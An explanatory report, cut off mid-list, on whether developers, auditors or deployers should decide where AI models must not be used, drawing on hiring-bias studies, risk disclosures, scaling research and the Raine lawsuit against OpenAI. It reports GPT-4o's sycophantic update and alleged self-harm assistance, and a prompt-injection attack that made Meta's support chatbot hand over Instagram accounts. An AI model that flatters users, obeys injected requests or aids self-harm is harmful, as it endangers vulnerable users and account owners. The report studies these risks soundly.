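# Who Should Judge Where an AI Model Must Not Be Used: Developers, Auditors or Deployers

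## Who builds, audits and deploys AI models, and what each can know

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. The best-known models today are general-purpose. One large language model, trained mainly to predict text, can draft a contract, write software, tutor a child or sort job applications. These tasks are usually chosen by organisations other than the company that trained the model. Sometimes the model performs a task badly, or the task is one that nobody should give to a machine. Companies, regulators and courts disagree about who should decide where a model must not be used. The main candidates are the company that trained the model, outside examiners who test it, and the organisations that use it.

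Hiring shows how the work of building and deploying a model is divided. Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to it. A software firm builds the model into a recruiting product and writes the instructions for reading a résumé. An employer buys the product, types in what it wants from a warehouse supervisor, and gets back a ranked list of 400 applicants. A recruiter phones the top 20. Recruiting software of this kind is already on sale. *AI-Assisted Application Review*, Ashby's customer guide to one such feature, explains that an administrator at the employer switches it on and the software evaluates each applicant against criteria that the employer wrote.

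The company that trained and released the model is the developer. The software firm and the employer are both deployers, because each uses the model, or a product built on it, in its own work or service. Where the distinction matters, this report calls the software firm the vendor. A vendor that trains its own model is also a developer. An auditor examines a model, product or company against evidence and reports the result. For example, FairNow's *Bias evaluation for Ashby’s Criteria Evaluation model* (2024) looked for differences in how Ashby's software treated applicants of each sex and race, and found no evidence that any group fared markedly worse. A user is a private person, such as an applicant who asks a chatbot to polish her cover letter. When the employer's software ranks the same applicant, she is affected by the software but is not its user.

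Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies skip the vendor and use an unmodified general-purpose model for hiring. They also mention anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters do this without their employer's approval.

### Three jobs

Judging where a model must not be used involves three jobs. The first is to find the model's failure modes, the ways it goes wrong under particular conditions. The second is to decide which uses to ban. The third is to enforce the ban, which requires being able to notice a forbidden use and stop it.

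A party that can find a model's failures may be unable to restrict the model's use or see where it is used. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models from outside the companies that made them. For about 6,000 real American job postings, they gave each model pairs of applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or a typically White name, and asked it whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured the White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured the Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. But the three are finance researchers in Hong Kong, who cannot forbid employers to use any of these models and would not know which employers were using them.

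The employer, by contrast, can ban a use in its own offices by switching the feature off, but it is badly placed to discover reasons to do so. Gao and colleagues had about 24,000 pairs per model. An employer looking at one round of 400 applicants could not distinguish a two-point gap from random variation.

A developer's power to enforce a ban depends on how it supplies the model. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) compares several arrangements. If customers send their queries to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can back its legal restrictions with technical ones. If it builds a custom system under contract, it can write forbidden uses into the contract but may lack the resources to check whether the customer complies. If it gives the customer the model itself to retrain, it has less knowledge of what the customer does with the model and less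 control over it. A developer might therefore enforce a ban against one customer but have little power to enforce the same ban against another.

### Bad at the task, or the wrong task

Suppose the developer's documentation warns that nobody tested the model for ranking people. Ranking job applicants is then an out-of-scope use, meaning the developer did not design or test the model for it and advises against it. An employer deploying the model can still decide to use it this way unless a law, contract or licence forbids it, in which case the use is prohibited.

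The grounds for a ban also differ. One ground is failure, where the model does the task badly. Castleman and colleagues tested whether models could pick the better of two job candidates. For each of 186 job advertisements, they generated a résumé that met the requirements, then added or removed relevant qualifications to make stronger and weaker versions, so they knew which candidate was better. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs on average. Smaller and older models generally did worse, and when two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose.

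Other uses are wrongful however well the model does the task. An employer could ask the same model to read applicants' public posts and flag the women likely to become pregnant within a year. If the flags were usually right, that would make matters worse.

Whether a model fails is largely a question of evidence, but whether a use is wrongful depends on values, so someone must have the authority to decide on other people's behalf. The two questions overlap. Testing can show that a model picks the wrong candidate 4% of the time, but not whether that rate is tolerable, and the applicants who lose out may disagree with the employer who saves time. Bias involves both evidence and values. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unacceptable because they start from a principle of equal treatment, which their data could not have established.

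Technical expertise cannot settle every question about where a model must not be used. A developer may understand its model better than anyone else and still have no special claim to decide what employers may ask about pregnancy.

### What each party sees, and why it might not look

| Party | Sees | Usually does not see | Reason to look away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, its own tests, known weaknesses | The deployer's instructions, the people affected, the outcomes | Caution costs time and sales; knowledge may bring liability |
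| Deployer | The task, the setting, the outcomes | The inside of the model, the developer's full test results | A bad result is evidence against the organisation that holds it |
| Auditor | Whatever access it gets | Everything else, including later versions | It may depend on fees from the companies it examines |

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single actor in the chain has a complete picture. Companies keep what they know confidential and may not realise that they have created a risk, and some risks arise only from the way separately built parts interact. Better disclosure would reduce the secrecy, but it would help much less with risks that do not exist until the parts are combined.

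*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes a failure that depends on the setting. Karvonen and Marks tested hiring decisions by several leading models that had been instructed not to discriminate. The models showed very little bias in a simple test. The researchers then added details that an employer might include: a company name, a description of the company's culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over White and female over male applicants. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. A developer that had run only the simple test could have reported in good faith that its model was fair.

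Other failures seem to occur wherever the model is used. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* summarises tests of 11 models in which women and racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than White men. The difference persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the description of the hiring district, so it probably came from training, where a developer could find it. The researchers still advise matching every audit to the use, because a model may behave differently in another application.

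Test results also become outdated. Gao and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and found a racial gap of 2.12 points in favour of White-sounding names in the first (2023), a gap of 0.61 points in favour of Black-sounding names in the second (2024), and no significant gap in the third (2026). If a vendor swaps the model inside its product, the employer has test results for a model it no longer uses.

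Evidence about an AI model can be split between its developer and its deployers, as in the California lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*. Job applicants allege that screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software, rejected them because of characteristics such as age and race. The case is going ahead, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported in June, but nobody has proved discrimination. The applicants asked for Workday's bias-testing data and its customers' records on applicants. A magistrate judge refused both requests in May 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Legal privilege protected the testing data, because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give advice, and the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled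 the applicant records. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, adds that in July the court found that those records were in separate customer accounts, which Workday's contracts bar it from freely opening. An auditor would want both the vendor's tests, which its customers cannot count on seeing, and the customers' outcomes, which the vendor cannot freely inspect.

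Even an auditor with good access examines only what its client requests or the law requires. FairNow, for example, carried out a disparate impact analysis to the specifications of a New York City law. Such an analysis doesn't measure whether the software picks the better candidate, but an employer could easily mistake a clean result on bias for evidence that it does.

Incentives widen these gaps. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a record of a meeting of industry, government and academic participants in Singapore, notes that developers want to sell models without significant liability for what deployers do, while deployers want no responsibility for what they cannot control. This can leave many harms for which neither side takes responsibility. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who readily acknowledged harms but regarded addressing them as somebody else's job. Auditors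 have a conflict of interest too, because a vendor that dislikes one auditor's opinions can usually hire another. Eightfold's *Responsible AI*, a page on which a hiring-software vendor publishes its audit results, reports that BABL AI passed its interviewing tool in all three sections in 2026. The page adds that the auditor's fees are unrelated to its opinion, which is useful assurance but does not remove this conflict.

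Companies disclose little about what goes wrong with their AI systems. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. These filings only have to cover what matters to investors, so the omissions don't prove concealment, but anyone relying on the filings would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

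### Why general-purpose models make this harder

Older hiring software performed a single task, such as scoring applications. A developer might train a model on an employer's past applications, hold back some of the data, and check the model's scores against known outcomes. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a test has an obvious target, covers a known range of inputs, and gives the same result when others repeat it. The developer and the deployer often built the system together, so both could foresee most of the harm it might do.

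A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators rely on broad measures of reasoning or language ability, which often differ greatly from the work people give the model. Its behaviour also changes with the deployer's instructions and with fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). The risks vary by use and include discrimination in hiring, invented citations in legal drafting, and security holes in programming. Wang and colleagues argue that a rule covering the whole model must omit most of the detail that makes each use risky.

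Blame also becomes harder to trace. The participants in Singapore debated whether a developer resembles a supplier of raw materials, who is responsible only for their general soundness, or a maker of components, whose design choices shape the finished product and who may be the only one to know its flaws. Neither comparison quite fits. An engineer can take a brake pad out of a car and examine it, but Wang and colleagues observe that once a deployer has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate the developer's contribution from the deployer's.

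They still think developers should bear some responsibility, because only a few developers make large models, a great many businesses depend on those developers, and the developers keep control over core parts of what they release.

### Three simple answers

Reed and colleagues would not make any one party solely responsible, because that party would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. Still, developers, auditors and deployers each have a serious claim to be the judge.

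If the developer decides, one correction to the model protects everyone downstream, whereas an employer that uses the model to rank applicants can correct only its own ranking. For the gravest dangers, such as help with building weapons, a deployer's precautions may come too late or be too small in scale. Expert opinion gives some support to letting developers decide. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who was responsible for addressing 24 risks, based on each actor's obligation to act, capability and causal influence on the harm. General-purpose developers got median scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk. However, governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high, and responsibility for addressing risks is not the same as the right to forbid uses. Saeri and colleagues also warn that a developer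 who slows down for safety bears the burden alone while society at large benefits.

Auditors have a claim to judge because they can be independent. An outsider who neither sells models nor hires with them can put every model through the same test and publish the scores. Publishing results can lead companies to improve their systems. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an earlier case in which AI companies narrowed their systems' error gaps after an independent audit exposed them. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a report by a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, argues that some systems should not be used until someone independent has evaluated them. But an auditor with the power to keep a product off the market would in effect be a regulator, and would need a regulator's mandate.

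The case for the deployer begins with its choice of how the model is used. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) grades responsibility along the whole chain and assigns the choice of application, audience, safeguards and warnings to the deployer. Wang and colleagues want rules to apply in most cases to applications and their consequences, with technical features of the model as a last resort. By Strydom's account, the court in the Workday case reasoned similarly that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. The group bringing the age claim against Workday therefore excludes applicants whom an employer screened only on its own criteria. The comparison to a spreadsheet weakens as the software does more of the choosing. The judge let the case proceed because the applicants alleged that Workday's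 tools were rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

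## What developers warned of, compared with recorded incidents

Developers' claim to decide where their models must not be used rests largely on knowing those models better than anyone else does. If they also knew what harm a model would do, they would have warned of most of what later went wrong. Researchers can check this by comparing written warnings with incident databases, which are public collections of cases in which an AI system caused harm, drawn mostly from news reports. Journalists are more likely to cover sudden harms and large English-speaking companies than slow harms and obscure firms, so a database can show that something happened but is a poor guide to how often it happens.

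### Warnings in model cards

Many developers put their warnings in a model card, a short document that accompanies a model and states its intended uses, limits and test results. Cards can also tell people what not to do with a model, but this section uses them as a record of what the developer expected to go wrong. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) took a July 2024 snapshot of Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. The snapshot held 461,181 model cards.

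Only 64,116 of the cards, or 14%, had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's request for details unanswered. Excluding these and the sections that only pointed to another card leaves 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total. About 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, and only 2,672 cards had risk text of their own. In a 2022 snapshot, 17% of cards had risk sections, so such sections had not become more common.

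The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extract individual risks from the cards and sort them into seven categories. On samples of 50, it agreed with human annotators 90% of the time on extraction and 84% of the time on sorting. The researchers sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database the same way.

| Category | Share of 37,401 developer warnings | Share of 869 incidents |
|---|---|---|
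| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers mostly warned about bias and technical failure, which together account for about half of the recorded incidents. Some of their warnings, such as "makes mistakes", would apply to any model. Others were precise enough to act on, such as a note that a model has trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (words or parts of words).

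The study also drew on the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. Researchers had looked further ahead than developers. Socioeconomic and environmental harm made up 18% of the risks they listed, privacy and security 12%, and overreliance 7%. These shares are well above those for recorded incidents, but slow harms take years to appear and seldom make the news, so the researchers may still be right.

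The developers' warnings fell furthest short on malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. In one, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The closest thing to a warning in the cards was "outputs realistic faces", a risk listed by the developer of a text-to-video model. This describes a feature scammers would want, but not how they would use it or whom they would harm. Rao and colleagues think that both developers and researchers under-report such harms because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. Developers can't determine what people will do with a model by measuring its properties, such as how realistic its generated faces are.

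But unpredictability can't be the whole explanation. The danger was public knowledge, and malicious use made up 17% of the risks named by the researchers, who had no inside view of the models. That was four times the developers' share. It seems more likely that people who build and test models describe the models and leave out the users.

The comparison is also looser than it appears in the table. Rao and colleagues compared the mix of warnings with the mix of incidents, but did not check whether the developer of a system that caused harm had warned about that system, or whether the warning came first. Most models on Hugging Face are language models, while the incidents include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and a Google image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll. The researchers counted copied warnings every time they appeared, so a few popular cards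 carry a great deal of weight. And if editors prefer to cover deepfake scams over software faults, the true gap on malicious use is smaller than the one between 4% of warnings and 22% of incidents.

### Warnings in company filings

Allmendinger and colleagues did put warnings and harms in order of time. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings that 328 companies had made with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each incident went through the same steps:

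1. A language model labelled the incident with one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and identified the companies that had provided or deployed the system.
2. The model labelled the passages about AI in those companies' filings with the same 24 types.
3. The researchers checked whether any of the companies had disclosed the incident's risk type in the filings in force when the incident began.
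4. They checked again at the next regular filing.

Only 1,901 incidents had company filings from both before and after the incident. The company disclosed the risk type in both periods for 845 of these incidents (44.5%) and in neither period for 950 (50%). It disclosed the risk type only afterwards in 99 cases and only beforehand in seven.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's owner, Alphabet, had already disclosed a risk of that type in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Alphabet did not disclose a risk of that type in any filing before or after the incident.

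The whole collection shows the same divide. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which a system broke down, made errors or came under attack. They did so for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. Both figures include risk types that companies added after the incident. Counting only earlier warnings, which is the fairer test of foresight, lowers them to 62% and 1%.

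Counting an incident as disclosed when only the risk type matches is a generous standard. A human coder's labels closely matched the main language model's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, with scores of 0.92 and 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two language models were then used to check 94 of the incidents that counted as disclosed both before and after. Each classified the harm as described in the filing in 89 cases, but nearly half of these matches relied on a general sentence, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed", which counted as disclosure when its Bing chatbot produced fabricated answers in long conversations. A stricter standard would therefore leave more than half of the incidents undisclosed.

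Looser standards reduce the share of undisclosed incidents, but not enough to change the overall finding. Using seven broad categories instead of 24 risk types left 42% of incidents undisclosed, and counting a mention of any AI harm as disclosure still left 26%. The researchers also shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year to estimate how often earlier warnings would match incidents by chance. This gave earlier warnings for 29% of the harms to society, compared with the 1% observed.

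### What silence in a filing proves

The filings only have to cover what matters to investors, so they can't show that companies foresee technical failures but overlook social harm. A company may know that its search engine can ruin a newspaper but not expect its own shareholders to lose anything as a result.

Several patterns in the data suggest that financial incentives explain much of companies' failure to disclose risks. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of 72, although some of these incidents harmed the companies as well as other people. The cost of a single injury or software fault is small relative to either company's revenue. Tesla, whose business depends heavily on its cars' driver-assistance features, had disclosed the risk type before 93% of its incidents. The fraud incidents also fit this explanation. Companies never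 disclosed the risk type in 42% of them. The victims bore the loss, and many of the incidents were scam advertisements on platforms that US law largely shields from liability for what others post.

Disclosure isn't good evidence of foresight either. The share of the companies disclosing any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Companies began disclosing a new type of risk 972 times, but in only 6% of these cases the company itself had been involved in an incident of that type in the previous year. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies responded to a shared shock, and that their filings reflect the risks people attribute to AI in general more than the companies' own experience.

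The sample also leaves out important developers because private companies do not file. OpenAI, which was private, is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

A warning in a company's filing shows that somebody there had thought of the general type of harm. If there is no warning, the company may not have thought of the harm, or may have judged it immaterial. An auditor would need internal test results, risk registers and complaints to tell which. Model cards have a similar weakness, since a risk section may be empty only because the developer was in a hurry.

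### Predicting what a larger model can do

Developers have a harder time warning about a model they have not yet trained than about a system they already have, because they may not know what the new model will be able to do. Researchers have argued about this since 2022.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the developer Anthropic, reported that a language model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly as the developer adds computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The trend is regular enough for planning investments, but particular abilities can still appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter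 version got 80% right. The researchers compared this difference in predictability to weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than any single day.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines such jumps as emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. By that definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extending the trend from smaller models. One example comes from a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected the model's design was at fault. PaLM, a Google model with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, later passed the test through size alone.

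Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps may come from how people score the tests, since a different choice of measure can make a jump disappear. Suppose an addition has a five-digit answer, a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. If *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. The ability improves gradually, but a score that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer makes the improvement look sudden. Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this. On six tasks that seemed to show jumps, a finer measure improved even while the ordinary score stayed near chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on tasks with no partly correct answers, and that the finer measure did not show at what model size the ordinary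 score would rise sharply.

Later work has not settled the matter. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, accept that changing the measure sometimes removes a jump in performance, but add that other jumps remain. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%) as the models' error at predicting text fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small choices in the experiment could also change the result. On a test of common-sense questions, the performance of one research group's models followed a clean curve while that of another group's models rose and fell, although the two groups had trained on some of the same text.

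*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on specific tasks is still hard to predict reliably. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple law under controlled conditions. Outside those conditions, models that used similar amounts of computing power can differ widely because of post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. A deployer that fine-tunes a model adds more training, which the developer's forecast did not cover.

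Predicting a model's test score is different from predicting the harm it will cause. A developer might predict to the nearest point how well its next model will score on writing persuasive emails and still not know how many people will use it for fraud. Developers should therefore not settle their lists of banned uses from forecasts alone, before testing the finished model.

Even that test will miss some abilities because, as Ganguli and colleagues observed, an ability may stay hidden until someone happens to type the input that brings it out. Their example was *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found inputs that made it discuss any subject, so they could use a general-purpose model through a product meant for one purpose.

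### Tools that learn from past incidents

Records of earlier harm might help developers who struggle to imagine harm, and several research groups have built software on this idea. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that appears beside the window where someone writes prompts for a language model. The tool retrieves news reports of related incidents and uses a language model to suggest possible uses of the planned product, the people it might affect and the harm they might suffer. In an early study with ten people at Google, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harm when writing prompts.

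The main test had 42 participants, also at Google. Each listed possible harms from an email summariser unaided, then practised on a different product with Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a conventional written guide. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again unaided. People who had practised with Farsight named 2.4 more harms than before, and those who had used the simpler version named 3.0 more. The guide made almost no difference. Before practising, most participants started with how the software might fail. Afterwards, more of them started with who would use it and for what, the approach that Rao and colleagues found missing from model cards.

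Three raters, from a pool of seven, scored each harm for likelihood and severity, and the scores showed no significant improvement in either. The raters barely agreed with one another (kappas of 0.14 and 0.09), so the scores were unlikely to detect an improvement even if there was one. Participants also rated the panel of past incidents lower than the other features. Some found the incidents irrelevant to their product, and others did not want to stop and read news articles.

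*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system for finding past incidents that are relevant to a product. It compares the product with 2,034 incidents and ranks them by how much the product's makers could learn from them. An incident gains points for each of eight features it shares with the product, such as the type of technology, the field of application and the setting, and for similarity between their written descriptions. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens recommended a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters. A system that compared only the wording recommended one in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user.

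A judge preferred the RiskLens recommendation to the wording-only system's in 86.2% of comparisons across 50 products, and in 85.3% across 150 products from the following twenty months. The researchers then added 13 features that participants in a user study had asked about, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and local law, and the preference rate rose to 91.4%. They changed the judging criteria at the same time, so the rise can't be credited to the new features alone.

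However, the judge was GPT-4o, which had also produced the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so a result in RiskLens's favour was to be expected. One of the researchers independently judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is some reassurance, though the sample is small. The 21 people in the user study rated their own risk plans more highly after using RiskLens, but there was no control group, and the higher ratings may have come from spending an hour thinking about risk.

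*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) addresses the empty risk sections in model cards. It drafts a risk report for a model from the 2,672 original cards and 649 recorded incidents, and links each risk to a use of the model. Fifty AI developers compared its report with an ordinary model card while assessing a model for use in hiring, and 74% preferred the report. Drawing on old cards could repeat their omissions, though the incidents should partly correct this.

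None of these tests measured whether the harms that people foresaw with a tool's help later happened, or whether a warning led anyone to change a product. RiskLens came closest by using later products, but its judge still assessed relevance rather than outcomes. The tests do show that developers can produce more warnings with little effort, so a developer who has such a tool has less excuse for leaving a card blank.

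### Laboratory, setting and human choice

How much a developer can reasonably foresee depends on where the harm comes from. Developers can find some failures by testing the model themselves, such as losing track of long texts, misreading a dialect or getting sums wrong, and anyone with access can repeat the tests. The warnings in the model cards were most specific about these failures, and an auditor can fairly ask a developer why it missed one.

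Other failures appear only in a particular setting. The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair until the researchers added realistic details about the employer. A developer can imitate some settings, but it has to guess which ones matter. Participants in the Farsight study found imagining different uses the hardest part of the exercise. Deployers do not have to guess, because they chose the setting. But in Allmendinger and colleagues' data, companies that only deployed a system had disclosed the risk type before 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only provided it.

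Some harms depend on what people choose to do. In January 2026 Meta warned investors about prompt injection, in which someone feeds an AI system text that makes it act against its operator's instructions. In April, hackers used simple typed requests to get Meta's own support chatbot to attach other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, and took the accounts over. A laboratory test could have found that the chatbot would comply with such requests, but not who would make them or whose accounts they would take. For evidence about that, a developer has to rely on the record of earlier scams and break-ins, which auditors and deployers can read just as well. Whether the law treats such misuse as foreseeable is a separate question, which courts have begun to face in lawsuits over ChatGPT.

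## The ChatGPT lawsuits and the legal test of foreseeable use

OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs ChatGPT, so it is both developer and deployer. If a user comes to harm, the company can't blame a hospital or an employer for choosing the wrong tool. It can still blame the user, as it has in the best-known lawsuit against it. How far that argument succeeds depends largely on which uses OpenAI should have expected.

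### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, acknowledges that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

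OpenAI refines a model by scoring its answers on several measures and adjusting it to produce more answers that score well. For this update, the company added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new measure and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the measure that had kept flattery in check.

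The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of that process.

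Some expert testers who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their unease against favourable numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block future releases.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI found what the tests had missed. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this fast because it ran the service and could see how people were using it.

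OpenAI also wrote that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its published rules for the model discouraged such behaviour. But it said that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, because fewer people had used ChatGPT for it a year earlier. People at OpenAI had therefore foreseen the problem, but the company had not prioritised the users whom sycophancy could hurt most.

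### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court that August over earlier versions of GPT-4o. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their law firm, Edelson PC, contains allegations rather than findings, and OpenAI denies responsibility.

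According to the parents, Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They allege that when he wrote about suicide, ChatGPT kept the conversation going, gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out and offered to draft a note.

The parents blame the product's design. By default, GPT-4o stored personal details for use in later conversations. It also wrote as if it had feelings, agreed readily and invited further messages. Many people would find a chatbot more pleasant with these features. The parents argue that together they made a vulnerable teenager dependent on the chatbot, and that OpenAI should have expected this.

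They also argue that OpenAI weakened its rules on how the model should respond to users who mention self-harm. Their complaint describes three versions:

| Date | OpenAI's rule for the model |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not change or quit the conversation |
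| February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer in the category of disallowed content; take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm |

The parents read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, and say OpenAI dropped it to keep people talking. The wording they quote is narrower, and the 2024 rule required the model to direct people towards help. But barring the model from ending the conversation left it with fewer ways to stop one that had become dangerous.

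The parents' criticism of OpenAI's testing is harder to dismiss. It relies on a document OpenAI published with GPT-5, a later model, in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% for its handling of requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but 73.5% when tests had several exchanges. The parents infer that before release OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely with single questions, although it had designed the product for long conversations. The longer tests may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. But on the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. An auditor who saw only the single-question results would have had no reason to fail the model.

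The parents bring a separate claim for failure to warn. As they describe California law, a maker must warn consumers of dangers it knew about or could have known about given the science of the time. They allege that OpenAI did not warn teenagers or parents about emotional dependence or the limits of its safeguards, and that adequate warnings would have let Adam's parents monitor or prevent his use.

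### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its response on 25 November 2025. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports that the company attributed the death to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI added that he should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures. It also relied on its terms of use, stating in a sentence quoted by PC Gamer that users must comply with its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm".

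OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it. If a jury decided that ChatGPT played no real part in his death, OpenAI would win even if his use was foreseeable. But the parents only have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, so earlier suicidal thoughts would not by themselves defeat their claim.

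The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, rejected the argument about the terms, saying OpenAI was blaming Adam for engaging with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI had instructed the model to keep talking to people who raised the subject of self-harm, even though its usage policies told people not to use ChatGPT for self-harm. A user who confided in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may not have broken the terms, although asking it for help to act on those thoughts is much closer to what the policies forbid.

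### The rule on foreseeable misuse

American product liability law can hold makers responsible for harm from foreseeable uses of their products, including unintended ones. In the leading California case, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a worker was injured while operating a loader on sloping ground. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use. California's Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong because people predictably use products in ways their makers did not intend.

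Under *Barker*, a plaintiff can show that a design is defective in either of two ways:

1. The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
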